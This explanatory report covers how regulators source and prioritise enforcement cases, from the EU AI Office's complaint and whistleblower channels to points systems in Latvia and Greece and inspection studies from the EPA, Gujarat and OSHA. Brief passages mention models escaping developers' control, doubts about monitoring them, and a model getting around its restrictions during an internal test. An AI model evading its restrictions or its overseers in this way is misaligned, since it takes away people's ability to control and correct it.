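Some laws require companies to report their own incidents, as a German savings bank did in the Land Hessen case when it told the data-protection authority about an employee's misuse of customer data. A company usually knows more about its own incident than any outsider, and it may face a penalty if it stays silent. However, it is also the first to judge whether the incident is serious enough to report. It can interpret the reporting threshold narrowly, describe the event vaguely, or report so many trivial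 events that the important one is hard to find.

Mandatory reports also depend on how hard a company looks for incidents. If one AI developer monitors its models closely and reports ten serious incidents, while another barely monitors and reports none, the first may well be the safer company. An agency that investigates whoever reports most would encourage companies to monitor less. It needs to know how each company monitors for incidents before it compares their numbers, and it should treat an unusually clean record as a possible lead.

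Referrals come from other authorities that find problems outside their remit while doing their own work. A consumer agency, for example, may notice that complaints about a shopping assistant stem from a fault in the AI model behind it. The referring authority has already done some of the checking, but it may refer the cases it finds awkward and keep the ones that bring it credit. It also has to recognise problems outside its speciality, which is hard with a new subject such as AI.

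Agencies can also search for breaches themselves. In a 2025 case about the tyre industry, the EU's General Court revealed that the European Commission had used data analytics to monitor companies' calls with investors. This method can pick up public hints to competitors about prices, but not private chats between sales managers. Once companies know which records an agency reads, they can also discuss prices elsewhere.

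This work takes a lot of staff time, and it is easy to postpone because no complainant is waiting for an answer. The European Commission's 2015 inquiry into online commerce occupied about 15 full-time staff for 18 to 24 months. The auditors found that the quality of the Commission's market monitoring depended largely on the initiative, availability and experience of individual officials. The number of new own-initiative investigations had declined steadily since 2015.

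The EU's AI Office has an easier start because it can write directly to the main model providers. According to Mätzler, its first requests for information included extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk. But the answers come from the companies under scrutiny and cover only what the Office thought to ask. Random checks help catch problems the Office didn't think to ask about, because they don't require anyone to suspect something first.

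### Reporting to the AI Office

The AI Office has opened three reporting channels. One is a complaint tool for the AI systems it supervises itself. Complainants must give their name, the country where the incident occurred and a detailed description. The European Commission says it may forward complaints that belong with a national authority, but only with the complainant's consent. If the complainant doesn't answer the consent question, the complaint may never reach the authority responsible for it.

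A user can report that a chatbot gave dangerous advice, but few users could know that the company failed to test the underlying model properly.

The second channel is for downstream providers. They may notice missing documentation or a change in the model's behaviour after an update, but they can't see how the model's provider trained or tested it. Their complaints must show that they qualify as downstream providers and include enough information to assess the alleged breach.

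Many downstream providers will hesitate to complain, because they have to give their names and they depend on the company they are accusing. The Commission keeps the file for ten years after closing it, and the accused company can get access to it to defend itself, as PPC Land points out. The companies most willing to complain may be those that have already switched suppliers, or that compete with the accused company and want to embarrass it. A small company that relies on one model has much more to lose, even if its complaint is better founded.

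The third channel, the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, accepts anonymous reports and lets officials ask follow-up questions through a secure inbox. According to *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026), it is open to people with a professional connection to a provider, including employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies. These people can learn about unreleased models and unfavourable test results long before outsiders do.

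The EU's AI whistleblower tool opened in November 2025, but legal protection against retaliation began only in August 2026, according to Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool*. Even with that protection, anonymous whistleblowers may be easy to identify. If only five people at a company have seen a test result, anyone looking for the source of a report about it has only five suspects. The AI Act also offers no reward to compensate whistleblowers who lose their careers in a small industry.

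An independent researcher who finds that a model helps with biological attacks cannot use any of the three channels unless they work with the provider or build products on the model. They can still write to the AI Office informally, go to the press, or take the evidence to a member of the Scientific Panel.

### Alerts from the Scientific Panel

The Scientific Panel is a group of 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office and national authorities. Most work in universities, according to the European Commission, and their fields include model evaluation, cyberattacks and loss of control. The panel can send the AI Office a qualified alert if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk.

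The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the procedure. An alert needs the support of a majority of the panel's members, or 31 of 60. Once the Office has all the information it has asked for, it has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers, for example by requesting information or evaluating the model. If it decides not to, it closes the alert.

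An alert therefore gets a much quicker decision than an ordinary complaint, and it comes from people who can assess a danger before it has hurt anyone. The majority rule protects providers from alerts that reflect only one member's preoccupation, but it may delay a warning when the evidence is early and disputed, which is when a warning would be most useful.

The panel can also ask the Office to demand information from a provider. The request needs the support of a third of the members, or 20 people, and must serve one of the panel's tasks. The Office has to give reasons if it refuses, but the regulation doesn't require it to give reasons for closing an alert.

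Members cannot be employees or contractors of any AI provider. This makes them harder to influence, but it also means they learn about a company's unreleased models only from what others publish or disclose. They also have other jobs, and the regulation provides payment only for tasks the AI Office has requested, so an expert who prepares an alert on their own initiative may have to do so unpaid.

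On 9 October 2026, the panel held a special meeting about incidents in which developers had lost control of models. It also discussed whether people can still monitor what models are doing, and the prospect of AI systems improving themselves. An ordinary complaint desk would receive very few reports about these subjects.

### Press reports and public incident databases

Journalists can protect a source, compare several victims' stories and explain a harm that each victim had thought was their own bad luck. But they need stories that readers will care about, so they are more likely to cover a famous company, a strange conversation with a chatbot or a sympathetic victim than a small error repeated across a million insurance quotes. Companies and campaigners know what reporters need and offer them material about their opponents. Several articles about one incident may come from the same source,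 so an agency should trace them before treating them as independent evidence.

Public databases of AI incidents inherit these biases because they rely heavily on the press. The AI Incident Database, a non-profit project, collects reports of events in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or nearly did. People submit reports, mostly news articles, and editors group those about the same event. The OECD runs a monitor that uses software to find and classify incidents in news stories from around the world.

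Both help an agency to see whether a failure in one country has already happened in another. They are much less useful for comparing how common different harms are. An event normally enters them only if someone notices it, connects it with AI and persuades a journalist to write about it, ideally in a language that the editors or the software handle well. A deepfake of a politician easily meets these conditions, but the faulty recruitment program may go unnoticed.

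The databases also lack a reliable count of how often people use each system. Suppose one chatbot has 100 million users and 50 recorded incidents, and another has one million users and five incidents. The second has ten times as many incidents per user, despite its lower total. A rising number of incidents may reflect more harm, more use of AI or more reporters covering it.

Accidents inside AI companies are especially easy to miss. If a model gets around its restrictions during an internal test and harms nobody outside, there is no victim to call a journalist, and the databases will probably record it only if the company or one of its employees makes it public.

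## Scoring and ranking candidate cases

An agency has to find out the same few things about a rival's complaint, an employee's tip and a newspaper story before it can compare them. The European Commission's competition officials do this in an initial assessment. According to the European Union note, they start with what the informant sent and add their own knowledge of the industry, press reports, statistics and information from other authorities. If they still can't judge the case, they may send a few requests for information or interview companies. They then decide whether to investigate fully and, if so, which companies, markets and conduct to examine.

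An agency can quickly look up facts such as a company's revenue or whether it has broken the law before. It is much harder to judge how much harm the conduct causes and whether the agency could prove a breach, so any ranking at this stage depends on rough guesses about both.

### Criteria without points

Most competition authorities rank cases by discussing them against a list of criteria. The European Commission published seven in 2006:

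1. how much the conduct affects competition in the EU, considering its geographic reach, the size of the market and its importance to consumers
2. the market position of the companies, or how well the market works overall
3. how large and complex the investigation would be, and how likely it is to establish a breach
4. whether the complainant could go to a national court instead
5. whether the Commission has already examined the same legal question, or it is before the EU courts
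6. whether the conduct has stopped or changed
7. whether the case matters more for another area of law than for competition

The criteria have no weights, and the Commission can add new ones. Two officials who agree on every fact about a complaint can therefore still disagree about whether to pursue it.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has a shorter list in its *Prioritisation Principles* (2023). It considers a case's strategic significance, its expected impact, whether the CMA is the best body to act, the resources required and the risks. According to the OECD, the decision also depends on the CMA's other cases and its spare capacity at the time, so the CMA may turn down a complaint in a busy month that it would have taken in a quiet one. This is a sensible use of staff, but it makes decisions harder for complainants to predict.

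Financial supervisors also have to rank firms that have done nothing wrong, because part of their job is to prevent failures. The Financial Services Authority, Britain's main financial regulator until 2013, multiplied a problem's potential impact by its probability. Suppose a bank has a 1 percent chance of a failure that would cost its customers £2 billion, and a broker has a 50 percent chance of mis-selling products at a cost of £10 million. The expected losses are £20 million and £5 million, so the bank comes first, even though it probably won't fail. But nobody can measure a 1 percent chance precisely. If the true figure is 0.1 percent, the bank's expected loss falls to £2 million and the broker comes first.

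For a supervisor, probability means the chance of harm, whereas the European Commission's third criterion is about the chance of proving a breach. A company that destroys its records, for example, may be very likely to harm its customers but very hard to prosecute. Multiplying impact by probability also leaves out the resources needed to deal with each problem, so a supervisor has to consider those separately.

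### Latvia's points system

A few authorities give each case a score. Latvia's competition authority does so under a 2023 strategy summarised by the OECD. Officials score nine criteria, none of which deducts points, and add up the results. A case with seven or more points is high priority, one with four to six is medium, and one with fewer than four is low. For the type of violation, a case gets 2 points if it involves a suspected cartel or a dominant company that shuts out its rivals, and 1.5 if it involves a dominant company that exploits its customers, for example through excessive prices.

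In an invented case, four catering companies across the country have secretly agreed for five years which of them will win each city's contract for school meals. A former sales manager has sent the authority emails in which the companies share out the contracts, but none of them has applied for leniency. In the table below, the 2 points for a cartel are Latvia's own value. The other points are invented to show how the sum works.

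| Group | Criterion | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Nature of the infringement | Type of violation | 2 |
| | Impact and scale | 1 |
| | Duration and continuity | 1 |
| Companies involved | Number of participants | 0.5 |
| | Market position | 1 |
| | Repeat infringement | 0 |
| Other factors | Sufficient information | 1 |
| | Lack of other legal remedies | 0.5 |
| | Novelty of the question | 0 |
| **Total** | | **7** |

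The case scores 7 points, just enough for the high-priority band. If an official scored its impact half a point lower, its total would be 6.5, which falls between the medium and high bands.

Because the system only adds points, a serious case can score high despite weak evidence. The score also leaves out the cost of the investigation. The Competition Council of Latvia tells its employees to consider staff availability as well as the criteria, so a high score doesn't guarantee an investigation.

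The bands also don't show which high-priority case should come first, which matters when there are more such cases than staff can handle. The Competition Council of Latvia concluded seven high-priority cases in 2025, according to MLex's *Competition enforcement becoming 'more effective and modern', Latvian watchdog says*, and aims to decide at least ten in 2026. A target like this could help keep staff on serious cases. But quick and slow cases count equally toward it, so it also gives managers a reason to choose the high-priority cases they can finish soonest.

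### Greece's points system

Greece's system, which the Hellenic Competition Commission's *Decision 844/2024* (2024) sets out in full, turns the score into a ratio. Officials first add up points for impact:

| Feature of the case | Points |
|---|---|
| Cartel, including a trade association's decision to fix prices, divide markets or limit output | 3 |
| Abuse of a dominant position | 3 |
| Other cooperation agreement between competitors | 2 |
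| Inviting a competitor to collude, or announcing future prices to competitors | 2 |
| Agreement between a supplier and its distributors that contains a serious restriction or adds to the effect of similar agreements | 2 |
| Serious restriction within a franchise system | 1 |
| Essential or especially important product or service | +1 |
| Conduct that extends to another EU country, or covers all or a significant part of Greece | +1 |
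| New or important legal question, valid leniency application, or importance for cooperation between EU competition authorities | +2 |
| One or more of eight grounds for not investigating | −4 |

A case that involves several types of breach gets points for only one of them. If the total is above 3, officials double it. They then divide by 1 if the evidence is strong, or by 2 if there is only a basic minimum of evidence:

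Score = impact points (doubled if above 3) ÷ evidence value

The school-meals cartel gets 3 points for being a cartel, 1 because food counts as especially important, and 1 because the cartel covers the whole country. That makes 5, which doubles to 10. The emails are strong evidence, so the final score is 10 ÷ 1 = 10. If the manager had sent only one vague message, the final score would be 10 ÷ 2 = 5. The highest possible score is 14.

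Officials close cases that score 3 or less and investigate the rest in order of score. They normally score a complaint within four months of receiving it in proper form.

The Greek authority describes the denominator as the time and staff an investigation needs, but officials score it only on the strength of the evidence. Though strong evidence usually saves time, a case against a huge online platform could take many times as much work as one against three local builders and still get the same denominator if the evidence is equally strong.

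Under this scoring system, the strength of the evidence affects only the order of the cases that pass, not which cases pass. A case with 4 impact points scores at least 8 ÷ 2 = 4, so it passes even with weak evidence, while a case with 3 impact points scores at most 3 ÷ 1 = 3, so officials close it even with excellent evidence.

For example, if wedding photographers on a small island fix their prices, the case gets 3 impact points as a cartel and probably no more. It fails even if they all signed the agreement, unless one of them makes a valid leniency application, which adds 2 points. A case against a food producer that forces shops across Greece to charge a minimum price gets 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 impact points, and strong evidence raises its score to 8. A one-point difference in impact therefore leads to a five-point difference in the final score.

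The rule on geographic reach limits the problem because it is fairly generous. If there are no figures for sales volume, a region counts as a significant part of Greece when it has more than 3 percent of the industry's national turnover. Very small cartels will still often fail the test, which could give them a safe harbour in practice.

The eight grounds for a deduction are:

- the authority's power to impose a fine has expired
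- the companies are insolvent or no longer exist, and the authority could hardly collect a fine
- an agreement between a supplier and its distributors contains no serious restriction
- the conduct has ended without lasting effects
- the problem can be solved without an investigation, for example by a new law
- the authority has already decided essentially the same matter
- the complaint is mainly a private dispute
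- the authority can no longer find the complainant

Three of these grounds (insolvent companies, distribution agreements and conduct that has ended) don't apply if the case has points for legal importance.

The deduction works as a veto. It lowers even the most serious possible case from 7 impact points to 3, which is too few for doubling, so officials close it.

Officials can correct some bad scoring results. They double the score of any case that passed but is still low on the list three years before the deadline for imposing a fine. (The OECD's summary wrongly lists an approaching deadline as a factor that reduces a score.) The authority's president can also keep a low-scoring case open for objective reasons, and officials can later investigate a rejected complaint on their own initiative.

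Complainants never see their scores. According to Greece's note to the OECD, they can ask the country's highest administrative court to annul the closure of their case, but the court checks only whether the decision was lawful and will not change the score.

### Choosing cases within a budget

Both points systems score cases one at a time, but an agency has to choose a combination of cases that its staff can handle. The underlying problem is to choose the set of cases with the greatest total value whose total cost fits the budget. Mathematicians call this the knapsack problem. If case i has value vᵢ and cost cᵢ, and B is the budget, the agency wants to:

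maximise v₁x₁ + v₂x₂ + … + vₙxₙ

while keeping c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + cₙxₙ ≤ B

Here xᵢ is 1 if the agency takes case i and 0 if it doesn't.

An agency can start valuing a competition case by estimating how much it would save customers. The OECD's method uses the effect on prices, the revenue involved and how long the conduct would otherwise have lasted. If a cartel raises cement prices by 10 percent in a market worth €300 million a year and would last two more years, stopping it saves customers €300 million × 10% × 2 = €60 million. An agency with an 80 percent chance of success can expect to save them €48 million.

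The table shows six invented cases. The agency has 60 staff-months, or five people for a year.

| Case | Savings if it succeeds (€m) | Chance of success | Expected value (€m) | Staff-months | Value per staff-month (€m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online marketplace that favours its own products | 150 | 40% | 60 | 40 | 1.5 |
| Cement cartel | 60 | 80% | 48 | 20 | 2.4 |
| Bank's hidden overdraft fees | 50 | 80% | 40 | 16 | 2.5 |
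| Data broker that sells people's locations | 50 | 60% | 30 | 15 | 2.0 |
| Supermarket's false discounts | 20 | 90% | 18 | 6 | 3.0 |
| Gym's unfair contracts | 5 | 80% | 4 | 4 | 1.0 |

If the agency ranks the cases by expected value alone, it takes the marketplace first and the cement cartel second. Together they use all 60 staff-months and have an expected value of €108 million.

If it ranks them by value per staff-month instead, it takes the supermarket, the bank, the cement cartel and the data broker. These use 57 staff-months and have an expected value of €136 million, 26 percent more. The marketplace is the most valuable single case, at €60 million, but it needs 40 staff-months. The supermarket, the bank and the data broker together need 37 and are worth €88 million.

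Ranking by value per staff-month doesn't always find the best set, because the agency can't take on part of a case. If the agency had only 51 staff-months, it would again take the supermarket, the bank and the cement cartel, which use 42. The data broker needs 15 and only 9 are left, so the agency would add the gym instead and reach €110 million. The cement cartel, the bank and the data broker would be a better set, using exactly 51 staff-months and worth €118 million.

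With six cases there are only 64 possible combinations, so a spreadsheet can check them all. Estimating each case's value and the resources it will need is harder. The OECD suggests recording the resources past cases used and later studying what some of them achieved. Without such records, an agency may keep underestimating how much work the same kinds of case take. If marketplace cases usually take 60 staff-months rather than 40, the marketplace case in this example would use up the whole budget.

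### How far to trust a ranking

An agency should include the chance of success when it scores a case, because a case that fails may leave the harm in place. But this favours easy cases. A company that hides its conduct well leaves less evidence, so the case against it gets a lower score. A company with a lot of money can make a case more expensive and harder to win, which also lowers the score. An agency that always follows the ranking could end up pursuing mostly careless companies that can't afford good lawyers.

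The chance of success is also uncertain at the start, because the agency has yet to gather most of the evidence. In the example, the agency gives the marketplace case a 40 percent chance. At 60 percent, the case's expected value would be €90 million, and the marketplace and cement cartel cases together would be worth €138 million, slightly more than the €136 million for the best set without the marketplace. The agency's largest decision would therefore depend on its lawyers' guess. A small first stage, in which a few investigators look for the most important documents, may be worthwhile because it improves that guess.

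Precedent and deterrence are even harder to value in euros. A ruling against one marketplace could change how others behave, and a clear judgment can help companies follow the law even if the agency loses. Surveys of companies and their lawyers indicate that enforcement deters other breaches, but they can't give a reliable euro figure for a case that hasn't begun. Greece avoids the calculation by giving 2 points for a new or important legal question, the same as it gives for nationwide reach and an essential product combined. A fixed score is easy to use, but it's hard to see why every precedent should have the same value.

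When a benefit is uncertain, it can help to ask how large it would have to be to change the decision. At a 40 percent chance of success, the marketplace case belongs in the best set if winning it would also prevent more than €70 million of similar harm elsewhere. Officials might be fairly confident that the true figure is above €70 million even if they can't say whether it is €100 million or €200 million.

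Euro values also leave out some kinds of harm. It is much easier to estimate what a cement cartel costs builders than how much it harms someone when a broker sells a record of their clinic visits. A €50 loss can also matter far more to a poor customer than to a rich one. The Dutch competition and consumer authority allows for this by giving weight to harm to vulnerable people. It gave this as a reason, for example, for investigating a company that sold alarm systems door to door to elderly people.

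When a score combines several criteria, small changes in the weights can also reverse the ranking, and few officials could justify choosing one weight over a slightly different one. Suppose officials score two cases from 0 to 10 for harm and for legal importance. A price-fixing case gets 8 for harm and 3 for legal importance, while a case about a new kind of contract gets 5 and 7. If harm counts for 60 percent of the total, the price-fixing case ranks higher, by 6.0 to 5.8. If harm counts for 55 percent, the contract case ranks higher, by 5.9 to 5.75.

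Officials who know the weights can also adjust the points until their preferred case ranks first. This is harder if they must write down a reason for each score, or if two people score each case separately.

These weaknesses are good reasons not to choose cases by formula alone. Brazil's contribution to the OECD argues that agencies should justify their choices in an organised way rather than follow a rigid checklist. BIAC, which represents business at the OECD, wants agencies to apply objective filters. Companies have an interest in predictable enforcement, but complainants benefit from it too.

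The two views are compatible if the score is only a starting point. Officials compare harm, evidence and cost even without a score, but they may do so differently for each case, and nobody can check how. Scoring requires them to consider the same factors every time, and a manager who wants to take a low-scoring case has to explain why. The OECD similarly warns that a purely numerical system may be too inflexible, but considers a scoring tool worth trying as an aid to judgement.

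In Latvia, a company called Gren Rīga complained to the competition authority that the energy company Latvenergo was abusing its dominant position, and submitted an economic study. The authority declined to open a case. According to Latvia's note to the OECD, an appeal court ruled in 2025 that the authority had neither explained which criteria it used nor properly assessed the study. Assigning points to the complaint would not have been enough to meet the court's objection, since the authority would still have had to explain how it got from the study to the points.

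An agency can also use a ranking to find the cases that need discussion, by varying the uncertain numbers within reasonable limits and seeing which choices change. In the example, the cement cartel stays in the best set with 60 staff-months or 51, and when the marketplace's chance of success or deterrent effect goes up. The agency can therefore start on the cartel straight away and use its meeting to discuss the marketplace.

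### How 30 competition authorities decide

The OECD's survey of 30 competition authorities, from February 2026, also asked how formal their procedures are and who makes the decisions.

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Are there written guidelines on case prioritisation? | 15 publish them, 6 have internal ones, 9 have none |
| Are there formal points at which to decide whether a case remains a priority? | 14 have them after particular stages, 4 at regular intervals, 9 leave it to managers' informal decisions, 3 gave another answer |
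| Who mostly decides? | 12 said senior leaders, 11 said the heads of particular areas, 5 said both equally, 2 gave another answer |
| What matters more, the substance of a case or practical factors such as staff and complexity? | 17 said substance, 13 said both equally, none said practical factors |

The answers to the last question suggest that many authorities may be closer to ranking cases by value alone than by value per staff-month. An authority that used value per staff-month would give staff time as much weight as value, because halving the staff time a case needs improves its rank as much as doubling its value. However, the question was broad, and some authorities may consider staffing only after choosing the cases they would like to take.

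In answer to another question, 23 authorities said who is responsible for these decisions. Fifteen named a panel or other group, and eight named one person, such as the head of the authority. Five of the 23 also had a special unit to help. A panel with members from different teams can compare a cartel with a case about a dominant company better than the head of the cartel team can, because that person has little reason to give up staff for another team's case.

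The OECD found no clear link between an authority's size and who chooses its cases. An authority's age may matter a little. Authorities where the heads of particular areas mostly decide were 59 years old on average, and those where senior leaders mostly decide were 45. Older authorities may have handled enough routine cases to trust their middle managers to choose.

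## How much capacity to keep for checks that no complaint triggers

A scoring system can only rank the leads an agency already has. To find unreported breaches, the agency has to inspect companies that nobody has accused, which takes staff away from cases with a complainant and some evidence. These checks can deter companies from breaking the law and show how common breaches are. How much staff time they should get depends on how well they do each of these compared with inspections targeted at likely offenders.

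### How the threat of inspection works

Becker (1968), in *Crime and punishment*, treated law enforcement as an economic choice. A society decides how much to spend on police and courts, which affects the chance of catching and convicting an offender, and it decides how severe the punishment will be. A company that cares only about money will then obey a rule if:

gain from the breach < chance of a penalty × size of the penalty

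Suppose a provider of a general-purpose AI model could save €3 million by skipping a required safety evaluation. If its turnover is €200 million, the maximum fine under the AI Act is €15 million, so the fine deters it only if the chance of a penalty is above 20 percent. If its turnover is €20 billion, the maximum is 3 percent of that, or €600 million, and a chance above 0.5 percent is enough. If the authority usually imposed a tenth of the maximum, deterring the large provider would take a chance above 5 percent. The small provider would be fined only €1.5 million, so it would save money by skipping the evaluation even if the authority caught it every time.

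The formula also shows the weakness of an agency that only answers complaints. If no outsider can notice a breach, the chance of a penalty is close to zero, so the expected penalty is too, however large the fine. Most of the deterrence against such breaches comes from checks that the agency starts without a complaint.

### Inspecting companies with bad records more often

Becker's formula seems to predict more lawbreaking than there is. *Regulatory Dealing*, a paper on American pollution control, notes that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rarely pursues the violations it sees, and that the expected penalty is small compared with the cost of compliance, yet companies comply much of the time. In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington proposed an explanation. In his model, the agency divides companies into two groups, inspects one more often and punishes it more severely, and moves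 companies between the groups according to what inspectors find.

In this invented case, complying with a rule costs a company €100,000 a year, and the law caps the fine at €200,000.

| | Good-record group | Bad-record group |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an inspection each year | 10% | 40% |
| If inspectors find a breach | No fine, but the company moves to the bad-record group | €200,000 fine, and the company stays |
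| If inspectors find compliance | The company stays | The company returns to the good-record group |

A company in the bad-record group faces an expected fine of 40% × €200,000 = €80,000 a year, which is less than the cost of compliance. If it looked only one year ahead, it would keep breaking the rule. But then it would never leave the group and would pay an average of €80,000 a year for as long as it stayed in business.

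If it complies instead, it pays €100,000 a year, but after two and a half years on average an inspector confirms its compliance and it returns to the good-record group. There it can break the rule again for ten years on average before an inspector catches it. The cycle lasts twelve and a half years and costs €250,000, or €20,000 a year. The cheapest plan is therefore to comply only while it has a bad record.

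On this plan, companies comply 20 percent of the time, and the agency carries out 16 inspections a year for every 100 companies. If it spread the same 16 inspections evenly, the expected fine would be only €32,000 and nobody would comply.

Half of those 16 inspections go to companies with good records. If the agency stopped inspecting them, no company would ever enter the bad-record group, and compliance would fall to zero. In this example every company with a good record is breaking the rule, so a clean record means only that no inspector has visited recently.

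However, *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted* (Raymond, 1999) showed that Harrington's result depends heavily on the assumptions that all companies are identical and that the agency knows their compliance costs. *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) tested the model in a laboratory, with people playing the part of the companies. Their behaviour changed less sharply between the groups than the model predicts, which the researchers explained by people's limited ability to work out the best strategy. *Regulatory Dealing* offers a rival explanation for the original puzzle, which is that an agency may tolerate breaches in some areas in exchange for better compliance in others.

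### Escalating scrutiny of American polluters

The EPA treats companies with bad records more harshly. It designates plants with repeated or especially serious breaches of air-pollution law as high priority violators, and they stay in that category until they resolve every outstanding violation. *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) estimates what this system achieves. An earlier version of the paper (2018) describes the data, which cover 107,705 plants from 2007 to 2013.

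| Status of the plant | Inspected in an average quarter | Average fine per quarter |
|---|---|---|
| In compliance | 8.5% | $40 |
| Regular violator | 23.4% | $610 |
| High priority violator | 39.6% | $8,050 |

Plants in compliance were inspected about once every three years, and high priority violators about once every seven or eight months. But plants were in compliance more than 95 percent of the time, so compliant plants still received about 86 percent of all inspections. These inspections were mostly routine but not random, since their frequency depended on a plant's size and local air quality.

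The researchers then used a model of plants' decisions to simulate a system in which regular and high-priority violators pay the same fines. If total fines stayed the same, pollution damage would rise by 164 percent. To keep pollution damage constant, the EPA would have to increase fines by 519 percent. In the earlier version, whose totals differ slightly, the share of plants in the high-priority category would rise from 1.3 to 30 percent without the higher fines for high-priority violators, and the EPA would have to conduct more than twice as many inspections. Doubling the fines for high-priority violators, by contrast, would reduce pollution damage by only about 3 percent.

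This is good evidence that an agency can get more out of modest fines by saving the heavy ones for repeat offenders. It is much weaker evidence about inspections. Blundell and colleagues kept the EPA's inspection rules fixed in every simulation, so their results cannot show what would happen if the EPA inspected clean plants half as often.

### Inspectors' judgement against a lottery in Gujarat

In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) tested inspections in an experiment with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in India. According to the *Supplement to “The Value of Regulatory Discretion”* (2018), the experiment covered 960 plants and began in August 2009. The regulator continued as usual at 480 plants and roughly doubled the rate of inspection at the other 480, assigning the extra visits at random. The officials who decided on penalties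 did not know which group a report came from.

The extra visits raised compliance only slightly. Microeconomic Insights' *More Precise Regulation can Lower Pollution in India*, a summary by the researchers, explains that the visits mainly moved plants from just above the legal limit to just below it. Inspectors found more plants over the limit, but no more plants at five or ten times the limit. The regulator already knew about most of these extreme polluters and visited them often. When it could choose freely, it inspected half of the plants less than once a year, while the ones it expected to be dirtiest might get ten visits.

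The researchers then simulated the same number of inspections with the regulator choosing the targets. They concluded that the inspections it chooses reduce pollution three times as much as random ones. This is the best evidence for relying on experienced inspectors, and an agency that wants to replace their judgement with a lottery has to explain why its own inspectors would be worse at choosing targets.

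However, two features of enforcement in Gujarat made random visits look weak. The regulator punished only extreme polluters, sometimes by closing the plant, so an average plant had little to fear even from daily inspections. The researchers compare this way of punishing to impounding the car of one speeding driver in a hundred. Random visits would probably deter more if moderate breaches led to moderate fines. The regulator also had poor information, because it judged a year of pollution from a couple of spot checks of about half an hour each. Its inspectors were better than chance at finding heavy polluters, but they could have missed many plants that were clean only during the visit.

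Random selection worked much better in a related Gujarat experiment on private auditors. Plants had been choosing and paying the auditors who measured their pollution. In the new scheme, the regulator assigned auditors to plants at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their measurements repeated. According to the International Growth Centre's *Does improved regulatory enforcement reduce industrial pollution?*, auditors under the old system falsified their reports, often placing plants just within the limit, whereas reports under the new scheme were accurate on average. The plants also reduced their pollution. Because the scheme also changed how auditors were paid, these results can't be credited to random selection alone. But repeating a random sample of someone else's tests takes much less work than doing them all, and it gives the tester a reason to be honest.

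### A lottery among dangerous American workplaces

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces workplace safety law in the United States, inspects less than 1 percent of workplaces a year together with its state partners. From 1999 to 2014 it ran a programme that combined targeting with a lottery. Johnson, Levine and Toffel describe the procedure in an online appendix:

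1. Each year OSHA surveyed 60,000 to 80,000 workplaces in hazardous industries about their injuries.
2. It put the roughly 3,500 with the highest injury rates on a first list and the next 7,000 on a second.
3. Each local office entered the number of workplaces it had the staff to inspect.
4. If an office couldn't inspect its whole list, software drew that number at random.
5. Inspectors arrived unannounced.

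The lottery created two groups that differed only by chance. In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) compared 6,977 cases from the 2001 to 2010 lists in which the software had drawn a workplace with 9,164 in which it had not. They found that an inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, a reduction of 9 percent. They valued this at about $125,000, or 35 times what the inspection cost OSHA. An earlier study of random inspections in California found a similar fall in injuries and, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, no sign that inspected companies cut jobs.

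Random inspections thus achieved much more in this programme than in Gujarat. This may be partly because OSHA drew only from workplaces that already looked dangerous. For every 100 full-time workers, workplaces on the first list reported 12.8 injuries a year that led to time off or changed duties, compared with 2.3 in the private sector as a whole.

OSHA could still have chosen its inspections better. Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024) summarises the researchers' estimates of how many injuries OSHA would have prevented with the same number of inspections under other rules.

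| How OSHA chooses workplaces | Injuries prevented, compared with the actual programme |
|---|---|
| Lottery among workplaces with high injury rates two years earlier (actual programme) | 1.0 |
| Highest average injuries over the previous four years | 1.9 |
| Most injuries predicted by machine learning | 2.1 |
| Largest reduction in injuries predicted by machine learning | 2.2 |

Injury numbers vary from year to year, so a workplace with one terrible year may have no lasting problem. Choosing workplaces by their four-year average reduces much of this noise and achieves three quarters of the improvement of the best machine-learning rule. An agency can also explain the average to a company that asks why inspectors have come. For most agencies, the simple rule looks like the better choice.

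All these estimates depend on the lottery. If OSHA had always inspected the most dangerous workplaces first, there would have been no similar uninspected workplaces to compare them with, and nobody could have calculated the effect of an inspection or the gain from a better rule. The lottery prevented fewer injuries each year than a better rule would have, but it produced the data that showed OSHA how to prevent about twice as many.

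Employers reported the injuries themselves, which limits the evidence. An inspection could scare an employer into reporting fewer injuries, or lead it to keep better records and report more. The researchers therefore focused on injuries that kept people away from work, which employers tend to report more accurately. The lottery also provides little evidence about workplaces that reported few injuries. *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies*, a researcher's blog post for the Center for Progressive Reform, warns that targeting by injury rate leads OSHA to many companies that fully comply. Such targeting also misses companies that hide injuries and those whose dangerous conditions haven't hurt anyone yet. OSHA partly addressed this problem by also listing some workplaces that had ignored the survey or reported very low injury rates.

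### Why past findings mislead

Agencies often decide where to inspect next by counting the violations they have already found. But inspectors can record violations only where they look, so the count depends partly on where the agency chose to look before.

Suppose an agency divides 100 inspections a year between two industries. In industry A 10 percent of companies break the law, and in industry B 8 percent do. In the first year the agency inspects 50 companies in each and finds five violations in A and four in B. It then divides each year's inspections in proportion to the previous year's findings. In the second year A gets 56 inspections and B gets 44, so A produces an even larger share of the findings. After ten reallocations, A gets 90 of the 100 inspections, although its rate of lawbreaking is only a quarter higher than B's.

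Ensign, Friedler and Neville (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, studied the same process in software that tells police where to patrol. They proved in a mathematical model that such software can keep sending officers back to the same neighbourhoods regardless of the true crime rate. Reports from residents can weaken this feedback loop but don't remove it. Complaints may therefore not fully correct the blind spots of an agency's inspectors, especially as complaints have biases of their own.

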